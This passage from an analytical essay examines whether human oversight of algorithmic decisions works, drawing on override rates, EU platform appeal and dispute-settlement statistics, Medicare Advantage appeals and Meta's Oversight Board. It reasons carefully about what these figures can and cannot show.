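These numbers don't prove that the humans are there only for show, because an override rate doesn't measure how many of the algorithm's mistakes they correct. Suppose two offices each handle 1,000 cases and change 20 of them, an override rate of 2%. In the first, the algorithm makes 20 mistakes, and the staff correct 18 of them and spoil 2 good decisions, so 2 of the algorithm's mistakes remain. In the second, it makes 150 mistakes, and the staff change 20 decisions picked more or less at random. Only 3 of those happen to be wrong, so 147 of the algorithm's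 mistakes remain.

An audit could tell the two offices apart. An independent expert would re-decide 100 of the cases that staff left unchanged, without seeing the algorithm's answer. The expert should find about 15 mistakes in the second office and probably none in the first. This works best when the right answer can be checked, such as whether someone qualifies for a benefit. For predictions of violence or crime, the expert can also be wrong, and the outcome depends on the decision. If the police protect a woman and nobody attacks her, the risk may have been low or the protection may have worked.

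Another method is to withhold the algorithm's answer in some cases, as Dane County did, and see how often staff reach it on their own. There, the comparison showed that most of the judge's 75.5% agreement with the algorithm would have happened anyway. Without it, an observer might have taken that figure as a sign of considerable deference. If an agency can't withhold scores because of safety concerns, it could ask staff to record their own judgment before they see the score.

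Neither kind of data is available for the three European systems, but other evidence suggests that reviewers deferred to the algorithm. The Dane County judge had only two options and still disagreed with the algorithm in 30% of cases when deciding independently. VioGén has five risk levels, so it would be surprising if police officers deciding independently picked the same level as the algorithm 95% of the time. In Poland, reviewers had heavy workloads and managers who discouraged overrides, which makes it even less likely that real agreement is the full explanation.

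However, the officers and advisers fill in the questionnaires themselves. An officer who thinks a woman is in more danger than the first result indicates could change answers until the level rises, and the records would then show agreement with the algorithm. Counting overrides would miss that influence. To detect it, an auditor would need the history of edits to each questionnaire, and preferably the woman's own account of what she said.

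The same doubt applies where no override rate has been published. In 2017, police in Durham, England, began using a tool called HART to predict whether suspects would reoffend. Officers made the final decision on custody or rehabilitation but frequently followed the tool, according to the EDPS. The EDPS proposes that where staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the organisation should treat the system as though it decided alone and design the oversight accordingly. That seems a sensible way to handle an ambiguous override rate, because the organisation has records that could resolve the ambiguity, while the people subject to its decisions don't.

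## Appeal records: who appeals, who wins and what changes

Appeals are easier to interpret than override rates, because a successful appeal is direct evidence of effective control. But to succeed, a person has to learn that they can appeal, file the appeal, get someone to review the case, win, and see the organisation carry out the ruling. Published percentages usually cover only one of these steps and omit people who dropped out earlier. The fullest records come from online platforms in the EU, which the Digital Services Act (DSA) requires to publish figures on complaints.

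### From a moderation decision to a complaint

Since the DSA took effect, users have appealed 165 million moderation decisions through platforms' own complaint systems, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). The platforms reversed 30% of them, or almost 50 million.

According to an EU factsheet held by the Danish parliament, there are between 17 million and more than 40 million moderation decisions a day. That is roughly 12 to 29 billion over two years, so users contested around 1% of them.

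That 1% is a poor guide to social media, though, because most of the decisions in the EU's public database come from Google Shopping, as Maynard points out in *From Aggregate Reports to Individual Decisions*. Nearly all of Google Shopping's decisions concern product listings, and a shop that loses one listing out of thousands has less reason to complain than someone who loses an account.

It is better to compare complaints and decisions at the same company over the same six months. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, list how often each platform said it had enforced its own rules in the second half of 2025. Maynard, in *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, compiles the complaints from the platforms' reports for the same period. Dividing one by the other gives these rough rates:

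| Second half of 2025 | Facebook and Instagram | TikTok | Snapchat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderation decisions | 227.7 million | 258.7 million | 19.8 million |
| Complaints | 15.3 million | 15.4 million | 0.13 million |
| Complaints per 100 decisions | 6.7 | 6.0 | 0.7 |
| Share of complaints that led to a reversal | 36% | 46% | 12% |
| Reversals per 100 decisions | 2.4 | 2.8 | 0.08 |

The three largest services in the table received six or seven complaints for every 100 decisions. The share of decisions that people contested is probably somewhat lower, because users can also complain when a platform rejects their report about someone else's post. But TikTok entered only 169 million such decisions in the EU's database, and using that total would raise its rate from 6% to 9%.

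People seem to be complaining more. In the second half of 2024, users challenged more than 16 million removals by Meta and TikTok, and the companies reversed almost 35% of them. A year later, the two companies received nearly 31 million complaints. Some of the increase may come from a new reporting template and a broader count, since the earlier figure covered only removals.

Algorithms made many of these decisions alone, but the exact share is uncertain. The European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database* classed 43% of 3.8 billion recent decisions as fully automated. *The Hidden Patterns in 10 Billion Content Moderation Decisions* (Kamanda) found that humans had some part in 43% of social media decisions between June 2024 and June 2025, which would mean that 57% were fully automated. *Trading nuance for scale?* (Papaevangelou and Votta, 2025) found that eight large platforms had automated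 the vast majority of 439 million decisions in late 2023 and early 2024.

Platforms also label automation inconsistently. Trujillo and colleagues found that Facebook and Instagram marked none of their decisions in the database as fully automated, although their reports describe extensive automated moderation. TikTok marked 91% of its decisions as fully automated. The published totals also don't link complaints to the decisions behind them, so readers can't tell whether people win more often against an algorithm than against a human moderator.

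### Why an overturn rate is not an error rate

TikTok's *Digital Services Act* (2025) reports an accuracy of 99.2% for the first half of 2025. In the second half, TikTok reversed its decision in 46% of complaints. Both figures could be right, because the first covers removals in general and the second covers only contested decisions.

Let w be the share of decisions that are wrong, a the share of wrongly treated people who appeal, and b the share of rightly treated people who do. If reviewers never make mistakes, then

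overturn rate = wa / (wa + (1 − w)b).

Suppose a platform removes 10,000 posts, 200 of them wrongly. Users appeal half of the 200 wrongful removals and 1% of the other 9,800. If reviewers decide every appeal correctly, they overturn 100 of the 198 appealed removals, or 51%, although only 2% of all removals were wrong.

Now suppose the platform adds a one-tap appeal button, and 10% of the users who broke the rules press it. The platform then receives 980 bad appeals along with the 100 good ones, and the overturn rate falls to 9% even though moderation hasn't changed. In both versions, another 100 people wrongly lost a post and never appealed.

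Actual reversal rates vary even more. Maynard reports that YouTube reversed its decision in 9.6% of complaints and the clothing retailer SHEIN in 93.5%. YouTube may moderate more accurately, attract weaker complaints or review them less generously, but we can't tell which from the rate alone. YouTube also took action 1.5 million times in six months against users for filing manifestly unfounded complaints. The DSA allows platforms to temporarily stop processing such users' complaints, which protects reviewers' time but could shut out someone whose next complaint is valid.

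Appeal records can still be useful for checking a platform's claims. Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026), in *Accounting for Trust and Safety*, a theoretical paper from Meta, treat successful appeals as a minimum. If a platform reverses R decisions and a share ε of those reversals were not really admissions of error, the number of wrong decisions F must satisfy

F ≥ (1 − ε)R.

People who were wronged but never appealed can only make F larger, so the minimum holds no matter who appeals. In the paper's example, a platform removes a million posts, aims for an error rate of at most 3% (30,000 posts), and reverses 47,000 removals. It has missed its target unless more than 36% of those reversals were made for reasons other than correcting a mistake, such as goodwill or new evidence.

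By the same arithmetic, TikTok's minimum error rate for the second half of 2025 is higher than the error rate it reported for that period. Its reversals equal about 2.8% of its decisions, but it reported a precision of 97.6% for its automated systems, meaning that 2.4% of the content they acted on did not break the rules.

Agarwal and colleagues advise checking first whether two such figures describe the same decisions, and these probably don't. The complaints include some about rejected reports, while the precision figure covers only automated systems. The conflict would also disappear if about 13% of the reversals did not correct errors. The conflict gives a regulator good reason to ask TikTok for matching records, but it doesn't prove that TikTok's figure is wrong. The DSA doesn't make such checks easy, because it requires platforms to publish their accuracy but not to set a target beforehand.

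### Getting an outside body to look

A user who loses an internal complaint can take the case to an outside dispute settlement body, but very few do. In the second half of 2025, the largest platforms rejected about 27.6 million complaints, while these bodies received 14,989 disputes, about one for every 1,800 rejections.

Many users may not know that out-of-court dispute settlement bodies exist. Platforms must tell them, but Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* for April 2025 to March 2026 says platforms have made no progress on doing this clearly. The Centre is one of these bodies and covers Facebook, Instagram, Threads, TikTok, Pinterest and YouTube. It began with a grant, according to the Stanford Center for Internet and Society's *What we can learn from the first Digital Services Act out-of-court dispute*. In July 2025, a network of such bodies asked TikTok to improve its notices.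 TikTok replied that it expected to make changes by the end of the year, but did not answer a reminder in December.

Over those 12 months, the Centre received more than 24,000 disputes, of which 12,400 were eligible. The rest lacked information or concerned matters the Centre doesn't handle, such as hacked accounts and copyright. It made 10,285 decisions but could examine the disputed content in only 2,907 of them. It ruled against the platform in 59% of those 2,907.

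In the other 7,378 cases, the platform did not send the content within 30 days, so the Centre ruled for the user by default. These rulings are only procedural wins, because nobody judged whether the post broke the rules.

The 59% covers three very different kinds of dispute:

| What the user wanted | Eligible disputes | Decided after seeing the content | Decided for the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Their own account back | Over 5,000 | Under 150 | 35% |
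| Their own post back | About 2,000 | Nearly 600 | 52% |
| Someone else's post taken down | Nearly 5,000 | Over 2,100 | 63% |

Most of the cases behind the 59% came from people who wanted a platform to remove somebody else's post. They had a stake in the outcome, but the decision they contested was about another person's speech. Among people trying to recover their own post or account, the success rate was about 49%.

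Organisations also raised the average win rate. Three civil society groups that track hate speech brought more than 1,000 of the reviewed disputes and won 68% of them, while everyone else won about 54% of theirs. The groups know the platforms' rules and can choose their cases, and they partly wanted to collect evidence of wider problems. An ordinary user can't infer much about their own chances from the groups' success.

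People who lost their accounts fared worst. They sent the Centre more than 14,000 requests, of which just over 5,000 were eligible. The Centre could review fewer than 150 and ruled the suspension unjustified in about 50, or about one for every 280 requests. Meta supplied the content in fewer than 100 of the more than 4,600 eligible disputes about suspended Facebook and Instagram accounts.

According to the Centre, platforms sometimes reply that they can't find the content, even when the user has supplied all the details that the platforms agreed would identify it. Some send the user's profile description instead. Others argue that a suspension for repeated violations falls outside Article 21 of the DSA, which the Centre disputes. YouTube holds that the DSA doesn't cover comments at all. This account of the platforms' replies comes from the Centre, which is arguing against them and has an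 interest in showing that its work is needed.

Default rulings, which result from missing evidence, probably also did more than worse moderation to raise the share of decisions against platforms in 2025. In the first half of the year, dispute settlement bodies overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, according to the European Commission. In the second half, 85.5% of the outside decisions that Maynard counted went against the platform. Appeals Centre Europe began accepting disputes about suspended accounts in June 2025, and nearly all of those ended in default rulings. Counting its default rulings as losses for the platform raises the Centre's own rate from 59% to 88%. Maynard suggests other explanations for the increase: stronger cases may reach the outside bodies, or platforms may judge their own decisions too leniently.

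User Rights, a dispute settlement body in Berlin, has had similar difficulties. *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, reports that it received 8,749 cases and found 4,281 inadmissible, about half of those because they fell outside Article 21. In cases where platforms should have sent the content they had restricted, User Rights decided 66% on the basis of missing information, nearly always for the user. It found the platform's decision unjustified in 84.4% of all concluded proceedings, but in 72.1% of those where it examined the law and the facts.

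At the start of each case, User Rights sends the user's explanation to the platform, which can then reverse its decision. Platforms did so in 35.8% of completed cases, which ended without a ruling. This gives users both voice and effective control, and it is quicker than waiting for a ruling. But the share of cases resolved this way varied from more than half at one platform to about 2% at another.

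An internal complaint may offer less of a hearing than this. In October 2025, the European Commission took the preliminary view that Facebook and Instagram did not let users explain themselves or add evidence when they appealed. Meta denied breaking the law. Platforms that breach the DSA risk fines of up to 6% of global revenue, according to RPC's *Commission presses platforms on appeals notice and action and transparency under DSA* (2026). If the Commission is right, millions of these complaints were only requests for another review, much like the second of Kim's two kinds of appeal.

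### What happens after a ruling

Dispute settlement bodies can't force a platform to act, so a user who wins still depends on the platform to carry out the decision. Eder and colleagues explain the two ways User Rights measures what happens after a win.

The first measure is how often the content ends up as User Rights recommended. This happened in 64.9% of cases overall, in nearly 90% at TikTok and in around 13% at Meta. The measure includes cases that users lost because User Rights agreed with the platform, which then only had to leave things as they were.

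The second measure, which better reflects how much control users actually have, is how often they got what they wanted, either because the platform reversed its decision early or because it carried out a ruling in their favour. They did so in 69% of cases at TikTok, 53% at LinkedIn and less than 7% at Meta. Some of the difference may come from the kinds of cases each platform's users bring, but the tenfold gap between TikTok and Meta suggests that a user's chances depend heavily on whether the company cooperates.

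User Rights supplied these figures itself. Two of the article's five authors work there, and the other three work for Tremau, which sells software and advice on content moderation. Platforms pay for the proceedings, so dispute settlement bodies have a financial interest in attracting cases. Platforms must publish how many rulings they carry out, which gives outsiders one way to check the figures.

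Appeals Centre Europe can't calculate how often platforms carry out its decisions, because they don't consistently tell it what they did. It issued more than 1,000 decisions on the three civil society groups' disputes and knows of only a handful that platforms carried out. In March 2026, another group reported hundreds of racist comments about footballers after a match between Liverpool and Galatasaray. The Centre ruled against Meta in all 20 cases it had reviewed, yet several of the comments stayed on Instagram.

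Some users get their posts restored. In December 2025, a Czech photographer of artistic nudes complained that Facebook had removed a picture even though the photographer had blurred the nipples, as Meta's rules require. The Centre recommended restoring it for adults only, and Meta did so in March 2026. A Romanian user won a case against TikTok, which told the Centre that it had restored the post and removed the strike against the account.

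A reasoned ruling can help a user even if the company doesn't comply with it. Eder and colleagues argue that it may encourage a user with a strong case to go to court, or save one with a weak case the expense. A default ruling is much less useful for this because it doesn't assess the post. Companies that withhold the content therefore deprive users of both a review and an argument they could use elsewhere.

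Regulators could discourage platforms from withholding evidence. Platforms must deal with dispute settlement bodies in good faith, and Courthouse News reports that repeated refusals to provide evidence could increasingly attract scrutiny. Platforms, the settlement bodies, national regulators and the Commission have been discussing common standards during 2026, including what a platform should send when it has suspended an account.

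### Refused treatment in Medicare Advantage

American health insurance is a useful comparison because the stakes are higher and the outside review is stronger. In Medicare Advantage, the US government pays private insurers to cover older and disabled people. These insurers often require prior authorisation, which means they must approve a treatment before they will pay for it.

Insurers made nearly 50 million such decisions in 2023 and fully or partly refused 3.2 million requests (6.4%), according to the health research organisation KFF. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.7% of the refusals, and insurers fully or partly reversed 81.7% of the appealed refusals.

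About 374,000 refusals led to an appeal, and about 306,000 of those appeals succeeded at least in part. Roughly one in ten of all refusals was therefore at least partly reversed. More than 2.8 million refusals stood because nobody appealed.

In a 2022 report, the inspector general of the US health department tested more directly how often refusals are wrong. Reviewers examined a random sample of refusals that 15 large insurers had made in one week of June 2019, whether or not anyone had appealed. They found that 13% of the refused requests met Medicare's coverage rules, far fewer than four out of five.

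The 13% and 81.7% figures come from different years, but that probably doesn't explain a sixfold gap. Doctors probably appeal when they expect to win, and they can send documents that were missing from the first request. An insurer that approves a scan after receiving the right test result didn't necessarily make a mistake the first time. Even so, if the 13% rate also applied in 2023, insurers wrongly refused about 416,000 requests that year.

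If an insurer rejects a patient's first appeal, it must automatically send the case to an independent reviewer and follow the reviewer's decision. In the EU, by contrast, a platform's users must find a dispute settlement body and open a new case themselves, and the platform might not take part. Automatic referral removes two of the points where people give up, but it helps only those who file a first appeal.

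KFF's figures don't show how many refusals involved an algorithm. The best-known dispute concerns nH Predict, a tool that estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital. In 2023, patients' families sued UnitedHealth, the largest Medicare Advantage insurer, alleging that it used the tool to cut off care that doctors considered necessary. The company replied that the tool guides staff and families but does not decide coverage. In February 2025, a judge dismissed several claims but let the breach of contract claims continue.

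The families alleged that the tool had an error rate of 90%, because patients won about that share of their appeals, and that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. If both figures are right, at least 0.18% of the refusals were wrong. The appeals provide no evidence about the 99.8% of refusals that were not appealed, so the true error rate could be almost anything.

A US Senate subcommittee found stronger circumstantial evidence in 2024. UnitedHealthcare's refusal rate for care after a hospital stay rose from 10.9% in 2020 to 22.7% in 2022, while the company was automating more of its work. But the company also made other changes in those years, and the totals don't show what the algorithm recommended in each case. Federal rules now require Medicare Advantage insurers to consider each patient's circumstances, so an insurer may not end someone's care based on an algorithm's prediction alone.

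### The people missing from the figures

Appeal records don't show why people don't appeal. Some accept the decision or don't care enough to contest it, which is no cause for concern. Others never learn that they can appeal, don't understand the reasons for the decision, fall ill, or assume that they will lose. In a 2023 KFF survey, only about four in ten insured American adults said they had a legal right to appeal to a government agency or an independent medical expert.

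Little is known about how appeals differ by income or education. The EU's figures cover complaints and disputes but not the income or education of the people who file them. The nearest evidence is a survey by Duffy, Frasco and Trish (2024) of Americans who had received a medical bill they disagreed with or could not afford. Those without a college degree were less likely to contact the billing office about the bill, though most people who did contact it got some help. If appeals against algorithms follow the same pattern, people who are already used to arguing with institutions will benefit disproportionately.

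Language could have a similar effect. Users must fill in Appeals Centre Europe's forms in one of seven languages, although the disputed post can be in most languages spoken in the EU. Lithuania and Slovakia, whose national languages are not among the seven, are still in the top five countries for eligible disputes per person. But the forms may still be an obstacle for individuals. A Slovak association brought many of the disputes about hate speech, and its staff can presumably manage an English form better than many of the people attacked in the posts.

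Language may also affect how many wrong decisions there are to appeal. The Slovak association reported that the platforms' automated filters often missed hate speech in Slovak. The EU requires platforms to break down the accuracy of their automated moderation by language, but Trujillo and colleagues found that only four of the eight they studied did so, and X covered seven of the EU's 24 official languages. A user who writes in one of the other 17 can't find out whether X's software makes mistakes more often in their language than in English.

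Even large numbers of appeals can't fill these gaps, because appeal records leave out everyone who didn't appeal. A platform or insurer could draw a random sample of 1,000 unappealed refusals, have an independent reviewer decide each one again, and ask the people refused why they didn't appeal. If the reviewer reversed 20 refusals, the organisation could estimate that about 2% of its unappealed refusals were wrong. If 15 of those 20 people hadn't understood that they could appeal, it would also know to start by explaining that right more clearly.

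## Oversight boards: what they decide and what follows

A successful appeal helps the person who files it, but an oversight board can also help people who never appealed by persuading the organisation to change a rule. Meta's Oversight Board offers the best evidence on how often that happens, because the board and the company publish detailed records.

Meta, then called Facebook, announced the Oversight Board in 2018, and the board chose its first cases in October 2020. Its 21 members rule on disputes over Facebook, Instagram and Threads. Meta pays for the board through an irrevocable trust, so it can't take back committed money over a ruling it dislikes, according to the board's five-year review from December 2025, *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution*. But Meta decides whether to renew the funding. In 2024 it added $30 million to fund the board through 2027, and MediaPost's *Meta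 To Continue Funding Oversight Board Through 2028* reports that it has since committed another $13 million. The trust also helped start Appeals Centre Europe.

Meta must follow the board's rulings on whether a particular post stays up. The board can also recommend changes to Meta's rules and how Meta enforces them. Meta must respond to these recommendations publicly within 60 days, but it can refuse them. In September 2026, for example, the board ruled against deepfakes of a councillor in Scotland and a Muslim campaigner (Constantin, 2026, *Oversight Board says Meta's deepfake rules are fundamentally inadequate*). Meta had to remove the deepfakes from Facebook, but it could reject all nine accompanying recommendations.

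### One appeal in 8,600

Users can appeal to the board if Meta removes their post or leaves up someone else's. Very few of them get a ruling.

| Year | Appeals to the board | Decisions | Appeals per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 1,290,942 | 12 | About 107,600 |
| 2023 | About 400,000 | 53 | About 7,500 |
| 2024 | 558,235 | 65 | About 8,600 |

The total for 2022 comes from Gizmodo, and the number of decisions that year comes from Engadget's *Meta's Oversight Board says the company's rules are (slowly) changing*. The total for 2023 is less certain. Gadgetblog's *Meta's Oversight Board made just 53 decisions in 2023* gives 398,597, but the Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report* says the total rose 33% in 2024, which implies about 420,000 for 2023.

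The Oversight Board issued 65 decisions in 2024, about one for every 8,600 appeals, but a user's chance of a full hearing was lower. Of the 65, 31 were summary decisions, which the board issues when Meta has already reversed its decision after the user appealed to the board. The other 34 were standard or expedited decisions, about one for every 16,400 appeals. A user whose case ends in a summary decision still gets the result they wanted, and gets it faster.

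The Oversight Board prioritises cases that could affect many users around the world, matter greatly to public debate or raise important questions about Meta's policies, according to its *Meta's Approach To Disabling Accounts To Be Examined in Authoritarian Profile Case* (2026). If Meta's software mistakes a baker's photograph of a peach tart for nudity, the baker has an excellent case, but the board probably won't take it unless the same mistake happens to many other people.

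Users who do get a ruling usually win. The board overturned Meta's original decision in around 90% of its 2023 cases, according to the Oversight Board's *2023 Annual Report Shows Board's Impact on Meta* (2024). That amounts to about 48 reversals out of some 400,000 appeals. The 90% rate is a poor measure of how often Meta is wrong, because the board chooses which cases to hear.

An individual has better odds of success with the EU's dispute settlement bodies than with the Oversight Board, even though the EU bodies' rulings don't bind Meta. At User Rights, the Berlin body, users got what they wanted from Meta in less than 7% of cases. That rate is low, but it is still hundreds of times higher than at the Oversight Board, where roughly 0.01% of appellants win. Chu also concludes, in *The Role of Quasi-Judicial Oversight in Global Tech Platform Governance*, that the board is weaker than the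 EU bodies at providing redress to users. The main case for the board therefore has to rest on its recommendations.

### What counts as implemented

According to *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2026), Meta had responded to 326 recommendations by the end of 2025. Meta says it has implemented or is exploring 80% of them. The board's five-year review says that Meta "has implemented 75%" of more than 300. The two figures are close, but the board's own records from August 2025 show much less proven change.

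| Board's assessment | Recommendations | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fully implemented, with published proof | 60 | 19% |
| Partly implemented, with published proof | 47 | 15% |
| Meta reports progress | 89 | 28% |
| Meta says it has done this or already did, without published proof | 47 | 15% |
| Meta declined | 46 | 15% |
| Meta ignored or reframed the recommendation | 26 | 8% |

Published evidence shows that Meta has fully or partly implemented 107 of these 315 recommendations, or 34%. The board's figure of about three quarters also counts recommendations that Meta is still working on and those it says it has carried out but hasn't documented. The board's 2024 report described 74% as implemented, in progress or work that Meta says it already does. Its five-year review shortened that description to "implemented", which is misleading.

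The share of recommendations with proven implementation is growing, however. It was 27% in December 2023, according to *Burden of Proof*, an account by Shiffman, Miller and colleagues on the board's own data team. In its first year, the board mostly recorded only whether Meta said it would comply. It now states in each recommendation what evidence would count as implementation.

Meta judges implementation by a different standard. In its *Oversight Board recommendations*, "implementing in part" can mean that Meta agrees with the overall aim of a recommendation and will do some related work. "Complete" means that Meta has finished what it promised in its response, which may be less than the board asked for.

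For example, Meta replaced CrowdTangle, a tool researchers and journalists used to track public posts, with the Meta Content Library. The board asked Meta to move CrowdTangle's former users to the new tool within three weeks of their applying. As proof, it wanted a list of those users and how long each had waited. Meta declined to share the list, citing privacy, but described improvements to its application process and marked the recommendation complete. The board also asked that the new tool be at least as good as the old one, as shown by a survey in which at least 75% of researchers said they could continue their work. Meta pointed to its own list of product updates instead and marked that request complete too.

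Both counts give every recommendation equal weight, whether it asks Meta to clarify one sentence of a policy or to change who hears appeals. In one of its most important recommendations for decision subjects, the board asked Meta to stop human reviewers from judging appeals against their own decisions, without increasing the number of appeals that Meta closes automatically. An appeal offers weak protection if the original reviewer judges it, and almost none if a system closes it without review. In January 2026, Meta replied that it was assessing whether the recommendation was feasible.

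### What the rule changes did for users

In July 2022, a Facebook user posted a cartoon of Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, with a caption containing the protest slogan "marg bar Khamenei". The words literally mean "death to Khamenei", but protesters use them to mean "down with Khamenei". Meta judged the post a threat and removed it. In 2023, the board overturned the removal and recommended allowing the slogan in the context of the protests. The board later reported a 29% increase in Instagram posts containing the slogan.

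Meta said it had carried out the recommendation but gave the board no data on restored posts, so Shiffman and colleagues used CrowdTangle to compare the number of public posts containing the slogan before and after the change. They found the increase on Instagram but no statistically significant difference on Facebook, where the original dispute arose. The board's five-year review mentions only the Instagram result.

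A statistical test can show that the Instagram increase was probably not random noise, but it doesn't show that the new rule caused it. People also post a protest slogan more or less often as protests grow or fade. A comparison phrase that Meta had always allowed would help to separate the two. Let P₁ and P₂ be the number of posts with the slogan before and after the change, and C₁ and C₂ the number with the comparison phrase. The estimated effect of the rule is then

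(P₂ / P₁) / (C₂ / C₁) − 1.

The board's figure could be too high or too low. If posts with the slogan rose by 29% and posts with the comparison phrase rose by 20% over the same period, the rule's estimated effect would be only 7.5%. If posts with the comparison phrase had instead fallen by 20% as the protests faded, the estimate would be 61%.

The same problem affects its estimate for "shaheed", an Arabic word loosely translated as "martyr". Meta used to remove posts that used the word to refer to people it had designated as dangerous, and the word led to more removals than any other. After Meta relaxed the rule, the board's data team found that, among posts with over 50,000 views, 19.5% more posts per day contained the word in October 2024 to April 2025 than in March to August 2024. But Israel killed the leaders of Hezbollah and Hamas in September and October 2024, which probably led many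 people to use the word regardless of Meta's rules.

Some changes to Meta's procedures provide better evidence about agency because there is data on what users did. At the board's suggestion, Meta began in early 2025 to let people avoid a penalty for a first, less serious violation by completing a short educational exercise. Nearly 3 million users started the exercise within three months, and more than 80% finished it, which prevented a strike against their account. These users had effective control over the penalty, but not over the removal of their content. Users who broke no rule still have to complete the exercise or appeal to avoid the strike.

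The board also persuaded Meta to let users add context when they appeal. In February 2024, Meta received more than 7 million appeals against removals for hateful conduct, and 80% of those users added context. This shows that people want to explain themselves, but Meta has not published whether those who did were more likely to win. In October 2025, the European Commission took the preliminary view that Facebook and Instagram didn't let users give explanations or evidence. The board and the Commission could both be right if users could only choose a category, such as satire, which is close to what the board first requested.

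Better-targeted automation can help users without their having to do anything. In 2020, Meta's software removed a Brazilian user's post about breast cancer symptoms because it contained nudity. The board called for better detection, and Meta improved its software. Over 30 days in 2023, the improved software sent human reviewers 3,500 posts that would otherwise have been removed automatically. Meta did not tell the board how many breast cancer posts it removed in total, so nobody outside the company can tell what share of the problem those 3,500 posts represent. The figure also doesn't show how many of them the reviewers left up.

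Automation can also spread a single mistake. When a reviewer decides that an image breaks the rules, Meta can add it to a bank that its software uses to remove every matching copy. A reviewer wrongly added a cartoon about police violence in Colombia, and the software then removed it when other people posted it. The board asked Meta to recheck images that lead to many successful appeals, and Meta set up a team and a system to detect spikes in those appeals. A cluster of successful appeals can get an image out of the bank, so appeals also help protect people who don't appeal.

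### Banned accounts

For its first five years, Meta's Oversight Board could not review account bans, although users constantly complained to it about them. It began reviewing them in a pilot in 2026. The first case concerned an Instagram account with more than 70,000 followers that had posted pictures of a female journalist with a bullseye over her face. In June, the board upheld the permanent ban but criticised how Meta handles bans in general, according to its *Board Upholds Ban in First Accounts Case*.

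The board found that Meta had been too slow to act on the threats, which left the journalist in danger and gave the account holder fewer chances to change his behaviour. Meta had not published the restrictions it applies to Instagram accounts before banning them, and it had no long suspension as a middle option. The board said that users should get detailed reasons, including whether automation played a part, and be able to explain their appeal in writing. The case drew more than 750 public comments.

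But the board stated these points as principles rather than formal recommendations because this was a test case, Bell (2026) reports in *Even Meta's Oversight Board thinks its rules for banning accounts are baffling*. Meta therefore didn't have to give its usual public response to each one within 60 days.

Meta, not the banned user, brought that case to the board. Meta also referred a case that the board announced on 2 December 2026, about an Instagram account with Romanian fascist leaders in its profile picture and a racial slur in its name. Meta had banned the account in February, and the user had not appealed. These cases are reasonable ones for working out general rules, but they differ from those of people who lose an account by mistake and can't get anyone at Meta to look at it. When Meta chooses the cases, it can also leave out its most embarrassing errors.

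### Dependence on the company

The board admits that it has had "frustrations and moments when hoped-for impact did not materialize", and that it never gets as much access or influence as it would like. Engadget reports that the board once waited eight months for access to CrowdTangle, a tool that many outside researchers already had. It also published some decisions late because it was negotiating with Meta over how much confidential information it could include. The board has asked what confidence level Meta's software must reach before it removes a post without human review, and Meta has only partly answered.

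Meta can also make large changes without asking the board first. In January 2025, Mark Zuckerberg ended the company's American fact-checking programme. Three months later, the board said Meta had acted "hastily" and recommended studying the replacement. Jan Penfrat of the digital rights group EDRi told Dawn that moderation on Meta's platforms had got worse since the board began, and that effective oversight would need to be much bigger and faster, with the power to change whole systems.

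That criticism of the board's limits is fair, but it doesn't show that the board failed, because moderation might have become even worse without it. In *The Meta Oversight Board and the Empty Promise of Legitimacy*, Douek (2024) criticizes the board but credits it with being meaningfully independent, achieving real reforms and revealing how Meta works. Douek's and Chu's assessments are compatible if the board decides cases independently but depends on Meta for its scope, its information and the effect of its advice.

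*Meta's Private Speech Governance and the Role of the Oversight Board* describes a deeper mismatch between the board's method and Meta's. The board asks whether removing a particular post was a necessary and proportionate limit on freedom of expression. Meta moderates by probability and accepts that some removals will be wrong. If its software removes posts that are at least 95% likely to break a rule, some innocent users will lose posts even when the software works as intended. The board can restore one of those posts, but the others will stay down unless Meta changes the threshold or checks more posts by hand.

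### Police and city boards

In 2019, West Midlands Police in England and the elected commissioner who oversees the force set up an ethics committee to advise on data science projects. The committee sees proposed projects before the police use them and publishes its advice, but it can't veto them. Its members are outside volunteers, and it has no procedure for hearing complaints from people an algorithm has scored.

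In 2020, the committee considered a system meant to predict who would commit their first violent offence with a gun or knife. The developers had found a coding error, and after they fixed it, the system's accuracy fell from as much as 75% to below 20%. The committee unanimously refused to support further development in that form, and the police never put the system into use. The committee deserves some credit, but its advice was easy to follow because the developers had already found the fault and no officers had come to rely on the system.

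New York City's task force on automated decision systems had a broader remit and much less information. A 2018 law required it to recommend how people could get explanations of the city's automated decisions and what should happen when a system harmed someone. The task force included advocates for affected communities and held public forums. But the law did not entitle it to details of the systems, and in 2019 two members complained that the city had not given them the information they needed. The task force published general recommendations that November, and the mayor created a post to manage the city's algorithms. The task force could not stop a system, and there is no public record of the city withdrawing one on its advice.

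A board that can stop a system is harder to find. The council in Cambridge, Massachusetts, can refuse surveillance technology, but it is an elected legislature rather than an oversight board. The Los Angeles Board of Police Commissioners comes closer. Its five civilian members set policy for the city's police department, and its inspector general can examine the department's records. The department's LASER programme used a points system to pick out "chronic offenders" for officers to watch. In March 2019, the inspector general reported that the department applied the criteria inconsistently and that many people on the list had little record of violent crime. The police chief ended the programme the next month.

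The commissioners didn't have to use their formal power, although having it may have made the chief take the report more seriously. It is unclear how much the commission itself contributed, because campaigners had also sued for records and protested at its public meetings, and the department had already suspended the list of offenders in 2018.

| Body | Power | Access to information | Role of affected people | Change in a system |
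|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's Oversight Board | Binding on single posts, advisory on rules | Partial, often after negotiation | Users can appeal, anyone can comment | Many rule changes, some to software |
| West Midlands ethics committee | Advisory | Project papers before use | No individual complaints | One system abandoned before use |
| New York task force | Advisory | Little | Advocates as members, public forums | None known |
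| Los Angeles police commission | Sets department policy | Department records | Residents can speak at meetings | One programme ended |

Access to information fits the pattern of change better than binding power or representation does. Some change followed the work of each of the three bodies that could examine real systems or cases, but none followed the work of the one that mostly could not. Binding power doesn't seem necessary, since the West Midlands committee had none and Meta's largest changes followed advice it could have refused. Representation doesn't seem sufficient, because New York's task force had more of it than the West Midlands committee and achieved less.

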